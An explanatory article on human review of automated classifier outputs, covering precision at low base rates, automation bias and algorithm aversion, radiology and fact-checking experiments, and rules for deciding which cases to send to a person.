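# Human review of automated classifier outputs: when to check, how to check, and what it does to accuracy

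## Classifier scores, errors and what a reviewer can change

In human review of automated classifier outputs, a person confirms or overrules a machine's sorting. A classifier assigns each case to a category, such as a scan to "tumour" or "no tumour", a face to a name on a watchlist, or a post to "hate speech" or "acceptable". A classifier whose only categories are "present" and "absent" is a detector. Hospitals, police forces, online platforms and armies use classifiers, and many have a person check the output before acting on it, in the hope of catching the machine's mistakes. How many mistakes a person can catch depends on both arithmetic and psychology.

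### From a score to a flag

Most classifiers give each case a numerical score, which people often read as the machine's confidence. Whoever runs the system picks a threshold, and every case that scores above it gets a flag, a positive output that marks the thing sought as present. An alert is a flag sent to someone who may act on it. Raising the threshold produces fewer false flags but more missed cases, and lowering it does the reverse.

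Suppose a classifier screens 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a tumour. The base rate, the share of all cases that are really positive, is 1%. If the classifier flags 90 of the 100 tumours, its sensitivity, the share of real positives that it flags, is 90%. If its specificity, the share of real negatives that it leaves unflagged, is 95%, it wrongly flags the other 5% of the 9,900 healthy scans, or 495.

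So there are 585 flags, and 90 of them are right. The share of flags that are right is the precision, here 15%. Someone who has heard only "90% sensitive, 95% specific" could easily expect most flags to be correct. The general formula shows why they aren't:

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{base rate}}{\text{sensitivity}\times\text{base rate}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{base rate})}$$

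When positives are rare, the right-hand term of the denominator is much larger than the left-hand term, so precision is low. The same classifier, at the same threshold, has a precision of 95% on a test set in which half the scans show a tumour. Precision on a balanced test set is therefore a poor guide to how many of a clinic's flags will be correct. Overall accuracy is also misleading. At the original tumour rate, this classifier sorts about 95% of scans correctly, but one that never flagged anything would sort 99% correctly.

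A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, so about 80% of the cases it scores 0.8 should be positive. Calibration is separate from the ability to rank cases. If a calibrated classifier's scores and threshold were all halved, it would flag the same scans, but its scores would no longer match the frequencies. Calibration also depends on the base rate. A probability of 0.95 for each flag would be about right on the half-and-half test set but far too high in the screening clinic, where the right number is 0.15. Experiments are needed to find out whether reviewers judge better when they see a calibrated score.

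### What a reviewer adds

The reviewer is the person who confirms or overrules the output, and a decision to replace it is an override. Reviewers can go wrong by accepting an output that is wrong (undercorrection) or by overriding one that is right (overcorrection). Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, give each error its own denominator:

$$\text{undercorrection}=\frac{\text{wrong outputs accepted}}{\text{all wrong outputs}}\qquad\text{overcorrection}=\frac{\text{right outputs overridden}}{\text{all right outputs}}$$

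Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything has an undercorrection rate of zero and is useless.

If a reviewer checks all 585 flags and keeps 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones, 81 of the 90 true flags remain, along with about 50 of the 495 false ones. Precision rises from 15% to 62%, but sensitivity falls from 90% to 81% because the reviewer rejects nine real tumours. The reviewer can't recover the ten tumours that the classifier missed, because those cases were never flagged. A review of flags alone can therefore lower sensitivity but not raise it. Even estimating the number of missed tumours takes a separate check of unflagged cases.

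The reviewer removed about 445 false flags but also dismissed nine real tumours, a ratio of roughly 50 to one. A clinic where a false flag means a quick second scan might well reject that trade-off.

Review adds accuracy only where the reviewer's errors differ from the classifier's, and the 10% figure for false flags also depends on the assumption that the two are unrelated. If this reviewer, reading alone, would see a tumour in 10% of all healthy scans, that is 990 of the 9,900. About 50 of those 990 fall among the 495 false flags if they are unrelated to the scans that misled the classifier. But the same odd-looking tissue may mislead both, or the reviewer may read each scan with the flag already in mind and go along with it. A reviewer who follows the classifier in this way, keeping all 90 true flags and dismissing only half of the false ones, raises precision to just 27%. If the reviewer's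 990 mistakes included all 495 of the classifier's, review would remove no false flags, even though the reviewer's error rate on healthy scans would still be 10%.

| Reviewer of the 585 flags | True flags left | False flags left | Precision | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90 | 495 | 15% | 90% |
| Errs independently of the classifier | 81 | 50 | 62% | 81% |
| Follows the machine, dismisses half the false flags | 90 | 248 | 27% | 90% |
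| Dismisses half of all flags at random | 45 | 248 | 15% | 45% |

The bottom row shows why counting overrides can mislead. A reviewer who dismisses flags at random looks busy and sceptical but leaves precision unchanged and loses half the tumours. The reviewer who follows the machine lets through about 198 more false flags than the independent one but catches nine more tumours, so the follower is the better choice for anyone who would accept more than 22 false flags to find one more tumour.

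Reviewers catch some kinds of error much more often than others. Beck and colleagues had 2,784 online workers compare greenhouse-gas figures in company reports with values labeled as an AI's. The researchers had written these values, including the errors, by hand. Workers caught 82% of slips such as a confused digit and about 77% of values taken from the wrong year or emissions category. They caught 31% of the errors that required understanding the rules for what counts as an emission. Such reviewers would be a poor safeguard for a classifier that misapplies the rules, though a decent one if its errors are mostly confused digits.

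### Automation bias

Undercorrection is a count of errors. One explanation for those errors is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output, or to rely on the absence of an alert, despite available evidence to the contrary.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. In 1992 Mosier, Palmer and Degani gave pilots a simulated engine fire and an automated checklist that told them to shut down the wrong engine. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) reports that 75% of the pilots complied despite contrary cockpit indicators, while 25% made the same error with a traditional checklist. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues later gave the classic definition, which is the use of automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and ...". This can lead to omission errors, where people fail to act because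 the machine gave no warning, and commission errors, where they act on a wrong warning or instruction.

Skitka, in *Automation*, a final report to NASA, tested 80 students on a simulated flight task. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and the other half had only their instruments. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed 0.18. The aid gave a wrong instruction on six other occasions, and students followed an average of 3.92 of these, although the experimenters had told them that the instruments were always accurate and the aid was not. Even so, students with the aid responded correctly to more events overall, 88.67 out of 100 compared with 83.68.

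This cockpit research predates modern machine learning, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of automation bias in AI-assisted decisions too, including medical diagnosis. The report notes that the size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable.

In the screening example, a reviewer makes a commission error by confirming one of the 495 false flags even though the scan looks healthy. A reviewer can make an omission error only if they also see the unflagged scans, and overlook one of the ten missed tumours because nothing on the screen marked it.

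### Algorithm aversion

Forecasting research raised the opposite worry, that people discount a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies and reported that statistical formulas predicted better than experts did, and the experts reacted with disbelief. This tendency is called algorithm aversion, after the 2015 paper *Algorithm Aversion* by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey.

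In three of five studies, people used data from business-school students' applications to forecast how well the students had done. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own, would determine their bonus. Before choosing, some saw the model's forecasts next to the true results. The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error than the model's on the business-school task, and nearly twice the error on a task about airline passengers. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Those who saw both the model's and the human's results were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better.

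The phrase has since drifted away from the finding. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that in the control groups of those same studies, where nobody had seen the model make a mistake, people chose the model more often than the human. What Dietvorst and colleagues had shown was a reaction to visible error, and other researchers went on to cite it as a general dislike of machines. In one of their own experiments, Logg and colleagues asked 202 people to guess a man's or woman's weight from a photograph and then gave everyone the same advice, 163 pounds, labelled either as an algorithm's estimate or as the average of other people's. They measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

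$$\text{weight on advice}=\frac{\text{final guess}-\text{first guess}}{\text{advice}-\text{first guess}}$$

People gave advice an average weight of 0.45 when it came from an algorithm and 0.30 when it came from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would move to 152 after seeing the algorithm's estimate, but to 149 after seeing other people's. The preference for the algorithm was weaker when people had to choose between its estimate and their own, and among professional forecasters. A reviewer's job is closer to both of these situations than to guessing weights.

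*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 participants, partly reconciles the results. People modestly favoured AI (by 0.27 standard deviations) where they saw it as more capable than humans and saw no need for personal treatment. Otherwise they favoured humans (by 0.50 standard deviations). These figures measure preference, however, and preferring humans is an error only where the machine is in fact better.

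Algorithm aversion is hard to measure in a review task. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), 236 West Point cadets and 702 members of the public of similar age and education identified aircraft as their own side's or an adversary's. They then received advice and could change their answer. The study counted a switch to wrong AI advice as automation bias, which occurred in 9.0% of the public's trials and 3.9% of the cadets'. It counted failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, with rates of 45.1% for the public and 44.4% for the cadets.

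The aversion figures are probably inflated. Only people who first disagree with correct AI advice can show aversion, and the paper describes a filter for trials in which the AI contradicted the person's first answer. But the count seems to include people who already agreed with the advice. The public sample made 7,020 identifications, about 45% of them with AI advice, and half of those were in the easier rounds that the analysis used. That comes to about 1,580 trials before any filtering for disagreement, close to the paper's total of 1,592. Kahn and colleagues also caution that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

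### Weak and strong automation bias

A reviewer who confirms a false flag may never have looked at the scan, or may have looked, seen nothing wrong and confirmed the flag anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues call the first case weak automation bias, because the reviewer fails to consult contrary evidence, and the second strong automation bias, because the reviewer knows of the evidence but follows the machine. Both terms apply only if the reviewer could realistically have consulted the evidence. If the workload leaves no time to check, they would not call the resulting errors automation bias, and the fault lies with whoever set the workload.

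Their example of the weak form is an experiment by Lyell and colleagues, in which 120 final-year medical students used a simulated prescribing system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised commission errors by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that would have shown the advice was wrong. Skitka reported similar evidence. She told 70 students how reliable a cockpit computer and the gauges each were, and that the two disagreed. The students showed no overall preference for the computer, which suggested that people in her flight simulations had failed to check the gauges, rather than checked and discounted them.

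Jovchevski and colleagues illustrate the strong form with a study by Rosbach and colleagues, in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a sample, first alone and then with AI advice. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the expert abandoned their independent judgement for the AI's. The change improved the estimate in 29 cases and worsened it in 38. Those 38 cases, 7% of all assisted estimates, count as automation bias.

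The paper considers the objection that a person who is unsure, and who knows the system is good, may be quite rational to defer to it. It replies that trust is well placed when it matches the system's real performance, whatever the user's self-confidence. In its example, a loan officer knows that a scoring system saw few applicants with irregular incomes, yet defers to it about just such an applicant. That officer has trusted the system too much, however unsure he felt. This reply suits the loan officer, who had a specific reason to doubt the system, better than it suits the pathologists, who could not tell at the time which of their 67 changes would turn out badly. One bad deference is weak evidence of misplaced trust. The overall result is better evidence, since 38 changes were for the worse and 29 for the better, so on the whole these experts would have done better to keep their own answers.

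The two problems need different remedies. A reviewer who doesn't look at the case needs time and a reason to do so. A reviewer who looks but then defers to the classifier needs to know how often its flags are right. In the screening example, a flag raises the chance of a tumour from 1% to 15%, which is a good reason to examine the scan closely but a poor reason to set aside a clear reading of it.

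### The questions to answer, in order

1. Does review improve the decisions at all, compared with the classifier alone and with the person alone?
2. Which outputs go to a person? Sending a case to a person instead of letting the classifier decide it is called deferral, and the choice includes whether anyone looks at unflagged cases.
3. What does the reviewer see before judging? One option is an independent read, a judgement that the reviewer records before seeing the classifier's output.
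4. Should the screen show the score, and in what form?
5. How far should the reviewer distrust the machine, given its precision at the base rate where it will actually run?
6. What will keep reviewers attentive and competent, especially when real positives are rare?
7. What other evidence must support an alert before anyone acts on it?
8. How will the organisation measure the result, including the cases that nobody flagged? One tool is the seeded case, a case with a known answer slipped into the reviewer's work as a test.
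9. What does the law require of the person, and of the organisation that put the person there?

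## Testing whether human review improves the decisions

An organisation can test whether review helps before relying on it. It needs three sets of decisions about the same cases: the classifier's, those of people who can't see its output, and those of people who can. It then scores all three against the true answers, which must come from a source that did not use the classifier.

### Why beating people alone is not enough

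Many evaluations compare people's accuracy with and without the classifier's help but leave out the classifier's accuracy on its own. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment where this omission would have been misleading. People working alone spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy, and people who saw an AI's prediction reached 69%. But the AI alone scored 73%, so giving people the final say made the results worse. The researchers also tested photographs of birds, with the same interface, participant pool and AI accuracy. People scored 81% alone, the AI scored 73% alone, and people who saw the AI's prediction scored 90%, so review improved on both.

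Vaccaro and colleagues call an improvement over people alone "augmentation", and an improvement over both people alone and the machine alone "synergy". Augmentation is the right standard where law or ethics rules out automation. Elsewhere, review also has to improve on the classifier alone, which is usually cheaper.

The reviewers in the test should be the people who will do the job, and they should have as much time as they will have on the job. No reviewer should judge a case with the classifier's output and then judge it without the output soon afterwards, because they may remember the output.

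The test also needs about 2,000 independent judgements in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting the four-point gap between 73% and 69%. Using the same cases in every arm lowers that number, while relying on a handful of reviewers raises it, because one person's mistakes tend to resemble each other. In the screening clinic described earlier, 2,000 scans would include only 20 tumours. The organisers would have to add known tumours and then reweight the results to match the clinic's base rate, but reviewers may behave differently when tumours are common.

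### Establishing the truth without the classifier

An organisation already has its reviewers' final decisions, but using them as the correct answers can make both the classifier and the reviewers look more accurate than they are. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 100 healthy scans, and reviewers who see the flags accept 30. Those 30 false flags would then count as correct, which raises the classifier's measured precision, and the more often reviewers defer to the classifier, the higher it rises. The reviewers would score 100% whatever mistakes they made, because their decisions would be compared with themselves.

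*Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results at first, but only 12% by the second year. Measured against their reads, the AI's precision would have risen from 70% to 88%. The radiologists may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped questioning it, and the agreement rate can't show which.

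Follow-up scans provide some outside evidence. In cases where the radiologist had diagnosed a clot despite the AI's negative result, both the radiologist and the AI found no clot on 54% of follow-up scans done within 30 days. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment can also dissolve a clot in that time.

A definitive test or a later outcome is better evidence of the correct answer than expert judgment, if it is available for every case. Often it is available only for cases that somebody already suspected, because doctors rarely order further tests for a patient whose scan looked clear. The usual alternative is a panel of experts who never see the classifier's output. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had five experienced chest specialists give a probability for each possible finding on a set of X-rays,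 and counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 50%.

The choice of panel matters even when nobody on it has seen the AI's output. The AI in that study did better than 78% of the participating radiologists when judged against the specialists' verdicts. When the researchers instead used the pooled judgements of the other participants, made without the AI, it did better than only 43%, even though the two standards agreed in 89% of cases. A standard based on the judgements of the participants' peers probably reflects habits they share, which makes the radiologists look more accurate. An organisation should choose its standard before seeing any results, then check whether a second reasonable standard would change the decision.

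### Results from pooled experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. People with AI scored 0.64 above people alone, but 0.23 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39 below).

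The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46. It fell 0.54 below the AI when the AI was better. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of these systems, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. That would explain both the bird and hotel review results, but they did not test this hypothesis.

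This pattern is awkward for anyone planning a review, because organisations tend to buy classifiers that outperform their staff. But the results varied so much between experiments that the average doesn't reliably predict the result for any particular system.

Those experiments used AI that is now several generations old, but newer evidence still shows a loss. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a self-updating successor from the same research group, puts people with AI 0.53 above people alone and 0.35 below the better of people alone and AI alone. The confidence interval for that loss, 0.18 to 0.52, overlaps the earlier one, so the loss has not clearly grown. Nor does this result support the possibility, suggested by the 2022–23 studies in the earlier pool, that the loss was fading as AI improved or as researchers designed better ways of working with it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that those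 studies, taken separately, showed no overall effect in either direction.

The successor has 1,955 results comparing people with and without AI. Only 171 of them, about 9%, also include the AI working alone. An organisation can't use the other 91% to judge whether it would have done better to automate.

The same gap appears in medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4, a language model. Doctors with the model scored 76% and doctors without it 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 92%. AI support has done better in detection tasks, including a large mammography screening trial, but that trial compared AI-supported reading with ordinary reading and did not test the AI deciding alone.

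Human and classifier decisions can also be combined without showing the person the output. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that pooled human and AI diagnoses did better than doctors or AI systems alone, because the two made different kinds of mistake. Anyone who has run the three-way test can calculate a pooled result from the separate decisions of people and classifier, without collecting more data. If the pooled decisions are more accurate than those of people or the classifier alone, but the decisions of reviewers who see the output are not, the reviewers have useful knowledge and are combining it badly with the classifier's.

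### The radiologist experiment

Agarwal and colleagues found this among 227 professional radiologists, who read chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The AI, an academic classifier called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image. A radiologist in practice also has the patient's history, meaning the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers therefore independently varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities and whether they saw the history.

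Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's accuracy and saw its output on 50 example patients. They then estimated the probability that each possible finding was present and, unless they had ruled it out, said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung) and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

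The researchers used three designs to account for radiologists remembering patients they had already read. In one, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 under each of the four conditions, and never saw a patient twice. In another, 33 radiologists read 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The two-week gap seems to have been long enough, since radiologists moved towards the AI's estimate when it was on the screen but not when they had seen it in an earlier session.

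The AI alone ranked cases well. Given one case with a finding and one without, it scored the case with the finding higher 85% of the time. A formula that combined its score with a radiologist's unaided estimate did so 88% of the time, so using both could improve on the AI alone.

The radiologists did not achieve that gain. Seeing the AI's probabilities moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's, so they were not ignoring it. Yet on average their estimates came no closer to the specialists' verdicts, and reading took about 4% longer. Having the patient's history reduced their average error by 4%. These results support keeping a person involved, since the person knows things the classifier doesn't, but they don't support showing that person the classifier's output.

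#### How the radiologists misused the AI's estimate

To find out why accurate advice didn't help, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with an ideal reader who updates beliefs by Bayes' rule. In simplified form, their model is:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=b\times A+d\times\log\frac{q}{1-q}$$

*q* is the probability the radiologist gives the finding without the AI's output, and *p* is the probability they give it after seeing that output. *A* measures the evidence in the AI's output, as the logarithm of how many times more likely that output is when the finding is present than when it is absent. For an ideal radiologist, *b* and *d* both equal 1, and *A* includes only the evidence the AI adds to what the radiologist already knows.

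The best-fitting model had *b* at 0.26 and *d* at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence much less weight than their own. The paper calls this automation neglect, which is close to what this report calls algorithm aversion. But neglect alone can't explain why the AI made some readings worse, because a radiologist who adjusts a reading in the right direction, but not far enough, still ends up more accurate than one who doesn't adjust it.

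The harm came from double counting. The radiologists treated the AI's output as independent evidence, even though it was based on the same X-ray they were looking at. Suppose 15% of patients have a finding. A radiologist notices a faint shadow, judges it harmless and puts the probability at 10%. The AI's score, which rests on the same shadow, corresponds to a 30% chance. If the score were independent evidence, the rise from 15% to 30% would multiply the odds by 2.4. A radiologist who treats it that way, with the estimated weights, would move from 10% to about 15%. But if the AI has picked up nothing that the radiologist hadn't already considered, the probability should stay at 10%.

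A radiologist who made the same mistake but gave both sources full weight would have arrived at 21%. Urging reviewers to trust a classifier more could therefore worsen decisions in such cases, unless they also learn to allow for the overlap.

The model with double counting fitted the data much better than two alternatives without it, and only it reproduced the harm from uncertain AI scores. The researchers had not registered this part of the analysis in advance, so it deserves somewhat less confidence than the basic finding that the AI brought no improvement on average.

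#### Gains and losses behind a flat average

Agarwal and colleagues then grouped the readings by how double counting should affect them. In the table, error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the specialists' verdict, on a scale of 0 to 100 points. The average error in the experiment was about 22 points.

| Predicted effect of showing the AI's output | Share of readings | Observed change in error | Contribution to the average |
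|---|---|---|---|
| Helps | 25.1% | −9.5 points | −2.4 |
| Could help or harm | 52.4% | +3.2 points | +1.7 |
| Harms | 22.5% | +4.2 points | +0.9 |
| All readings | 100% | | +0.2 |

A quarter of the readings improved a great deal, but small losses on the rest cancelled out the gain, so a reader who saw only the bottom row would conclude that the AI made no difference.

An organisation can look for this pattern without the model by splitting its results by the classifier's score. In this experiment, radiologists did better with the AI when it gave a finding a very low probability, and worse when its score was in the middle of the range. They also did better with it when they were unsure, and worse when they were already confident that a finding was absent.

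Other reviewers may misuse a classifier for different reasons. Moehring, who co-wrote the study, told Krass (2025), in *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*, that the main problem in a separate fact-checking experiment was people's overconfidence in their own information. Moehring suggests training people to reason about probabilities and training classifiers to focus on what people overlook, which would reduce the overlap.

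### Which radiologists gained

Only 48% of the radiologists improved on average when they saw the AI's output. Agarwal and colleagues note that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicts who will improve, so a hospital would have little evidence for giving the AI only to junior staff on the theory that they need it most.

Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed data from all 227 radiologists on 15 findings, this time scoring simple yes-or-no accuracy. Accuracy was 90.09% without the AI and 90.61% with it. Among equally accurate radiologists, those who were better calibrated, meaning that their average confidence was closer to their actual accuracy, gained more from the AI. An improvement of one standard deviation in calibration was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 percentage points, about as large as the average gain. At the same level of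 calibration, less accurate radiologists gained more.

This makes sense, since someone who knows how often they are wrong should be better at deciding when to take advice. But the calibration result is clear only in the design where every radiologist read each case first without the AI and then with it. In the other two designs, the result points the same way but could be due to chance, so it is too weak a basis for choosing reviewers.

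It is safer to measure each reviewer with and without the classifier's output. But if a study uses the same cases to measure unaided skill and the gain from the classifier, a reviewer who happens to have a bad day in the unaided round will look both unskilled and greatly helped. To avoid this, Martin measured each radiologist's skill on one set of cases and the gain on others.

### Choosing whether to automate, review or leave the classifier out

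Accuracy treats a miss and a false flag as equally bad, which they seldom are. The three arms should compete on cost instead:

$$\text{cost}=\text{misses}\times\text{cost of a miss}+\text{false flags}\times\text{cost of a false flag}+\text{cost of reviewers' time}$$

The radiologists' recommendations implied that they considered a false positive about half as bad as a missed finding. Once an organisation has decided how much weight to give each kind of error, the arm with the lowest weighted total of errors is the one to adopt.

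| Arm with the lowest cost | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | Automate, and keep checking a sample | Fake hotel reviews: 73%, against 69% with review |
| People who see the output | Review | Bird photographs: 90%, against 81% for people alone |
| People alone | Leave the classifier out | Chest X-rays on which the AI was uncertain |

If people do equally well with and without the classifier's output, the classifier is worth using only if it saves time, which it sometimes does. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham studied, the number of scans each radiologist read per month nearly doubled after the hospitals introduced the AI. Patient mortality did not change, although mortality is a crude measure of whether radiologists are missing clots.

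If the classifier alone makes the fewest errors but the law requires a person to decide, the organisation should choose the better of the two human arms and attribute the extra errors to the requirement. The less typical the test cases are, the less safe it is to automate on the basis of the results. GPT-4's 92%, for example, came from written cases, which leave out the work of getting the facts from a patient.

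The choice between AI and human review can vary by case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to check X-rays for airspace opacity if the AI's score determined who handled each one and a radiologist's reading cost $10. When a missed finding cost less than $100, the AI decided almost every case alone. When a miss was extremely costly, radiologists handled 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's output. With ideal readers, far more cases would have gone to radiologists who could see that output.

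## Choosing which outputs a person reviews

Having a person review every output is the most expensive option, and the hotel-review experiment showed that it can be less accurate than using the classifier alone. An organisation can instead send people only the flagged cases or only those classified with low confidence, or it can use the score to decide how many people read each case.

Reviewing only flagged outputs takes little work when positives are rare. In the screening clinic described earlier, the reviewer reads 585 scans instead of 10,000, but never sees the ten tumours among the 9,415 unflagged scans. Suppose the reviewer read those scans too, again catching 90% of tumours and wrongly flagging 10% of healthy scans. They would find nine of the ten tumours but add about 940 false flags, or roughly 105 for each extra tumour found. Few organisations would accept that, though more would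 if the reviewer had a much lower false-alarm rate.

If people review only the outputs with uncertain scores, they check the ones the classifier is most likely to have gotten wrong. They don't see errors with high-confidence scores, so this method depends on the scores being calibrated.

### The reject option and learned deferral

A classifier with a reject option can decline to decide a case. C. K. Chow, who worked on machines that read printed characters, set out the basic rule in the 1950s. Let *x* be the calibrated probability that a case is positive, so that the classifier's better guess is right with probability max(*x*, 1−*x*). Let *d* be the cost of referring a case to a person, as a fraction of the cost of an error. The rule is then:

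$$\text{refer the case if}\quad \max(x,\,1-x)<1-d$$

If an error costs $50 and a referral costs $5, *d* is 0.1, and a person reviews every case where the classifier is less than 90% sure.

*Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (Ali, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter version on 5,000 medical notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi. The system deferred a note if the classifier's confidence was low, if the symptoms didn't support the diagnosis, or if the language posed a high risk of error. It accepted 72.3% of the classifier's outputs, and 84.4% of those were right, compared with 71.5% of all outputs. These figures imply that the classifier was right on only about 38% of the deferred notes, so most of the notes the system deferred were ones the classifier got wrong. But no clinician judged the deferred notes, so the combined accuracy of the classifier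 and clinicians is unknown.

Chow's rule charges the same price for every referral, as if people were equally good at every case. A badly blurred scan may defeat the radiologist as well as the classifier, and sending it to the radiologist then gains nothing. Learned deferral deals with this by also predicting the person's accuracy. A training procedure uses past cases that include both the true answer and the person's decision, and the ideal result is a system that follows this rule:

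$$\text{defer if}\quad \Pr(\text{person right}\mid\text{case})>\Pr(\text{classifier right}\mid\text{case})$$

Mozannar and Sontag published a well-known method of this kind in 2020. Such methods usually treat the person's accuracy on a case as fixed. But reviewers respond to the mix of cases they see, and once the classifier handles the easy ones, they may expect different answers or try less hard.

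### The V(x) rule

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, a paper they revised in August 2026, allow for that response by measuring it. They define *V*(*x*) as the probability that a person who sees the calibrated score *x* classifies the case correctly. An organisation would apply their rule as follows:

1. Adjust the classifier's scores until they are calibrated, using cases with known answers.
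2. Show people the adjusted scores on a sample of such cases, and record how often they are right at each score. This gives *V*(*x*).
3. Work out max(*x*, 1−*x*), the accuracy of following the score with nobody involved.
4. Automate the cases where *V*(*x*) is below max(*x*, 1−*x*), and send the rest to a person.

A perfectly rational reviewer's accuracy would never fall below max(*x*, 1−*x*), because they could always copy the classifier's answer. If accuracy is all that matters, the only reason to automate is that real reviewers sometimes use the score poorly.

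The method assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on its wording or on which other cases they receive. If that is true, one curve predicts the results of many untested arrangements. For example, if people see only the average score for a group of cases, their accuracy should equal *V* at that average.

The assumption is doubtful when the person and the classifier use the same evidence, as the radiologists and the AI did with the chest X-rays. An organisation in that position can still compare *V*(*x*) with max(*x*, 1−*x*), because it has measured both, but it should test any other way of displaying the score before relying on a prediction.

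### The fact-checking experiment

In July 2024, Agarwal and colleagues had 1,501 people in the United States each judge whether 30 statements were true. The statements came from a database built on Wikipedia, and about 65% were true. Participants saw a calibrated probability that each statement was true, derived from the language model GPT-4o. Unlike GPT-4o, they could search the web, and they earned 35 cents for each correct answer.

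Participants were right 73.5% of the time. GPT-4o alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, which makes the review look almost pointless. But the averages conceal large differences between scores:

| Score shown, *x* | Accuracy of following the score | Accuracy of people shown the score, *V*(*x*) | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 76% | 73% | Automate as "false" |
| 0.50 | 50% | 62% | Person |
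| 0.57 | 57% | 64% | Person |
| 0.81 | 81% | 79% | Automate as "true" |

Automation was better when the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and people were better in between.

The curve also bent upwards at both ends. Where it bends upwards, showing reviewers exact scores is at least as good as showing them blurred ones. Suppose half of a group of statements score 0.2 and half score 0.6. Showing the exact scores gives the average of *V*(0.2) and *V*(0.6). If the curve bends upwards, that average is higher than *V*(0.4), which is the result of showing "0.4" for all of them.

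In September 2024 the researchers tested five policies on 2,000 new participants, who each judged eight statements under each policy. The "Predicted" values in the table were calculated from the July curve, except in the third row, which gives the accuracy observed in July.

| Who decides | What people see | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI when confident, people otherwise | Exact score | 75.1% | 74.9% |
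| AI when confident, people otherwise | No individual scores | 74.8% | 74.7% |
| People always | Exact score | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| People always | One of three score levels | 73.2% | 72.5% |
| People always | No individual scores | 67.3% | 68.9% |

Dividing the work between people and GPT-4o beat full automation by 1.6 points and beat having people review everything with the score in view by 2.6 points. Showing the score mattered a good deal when people decided everything. Once GPT-4o handled the confident cases, showing people its score on the rest added 0.2 points, which could easily be due to chance. People did about as well whichever score between 0.33 and 0.69 they saw. An organisation that automates confident cases could therefore hide the score from reviewers with almost no loss of accuracy.

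The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The policy with no automation and no scores did better than predicted, probably because the statements GPT-4o was sure about were also easier for people. Treating people's accuracy as fixed would have given much worse predictions. Participants were right 73% of the time when they saw the lowest of the three score levels, but a prediction based on their accuracy on the same range of statements without any score would have been 61%.

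#### Effort and overconfidence

Participants could do worse than the score by not checking, or by checking and then giving their own findings too much weight, and they did some of both. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the score was 1 than when it was 0.5. But the researchers estimate that this reduced effort hardly affected the quality of participants' own evidence. If participants had judged by that evidence alone, the reduced effort would have lowered their accuracy by 0.1 percentage points overall and by 2.7 points on statements scored below 0.25.

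Participants were overconfident in their own evidence. Of the statements they called definitely true, 16% were false, and of those they called definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting participants' neglect of the AI would have raised it by 0.1. They did not preregister this analysis.

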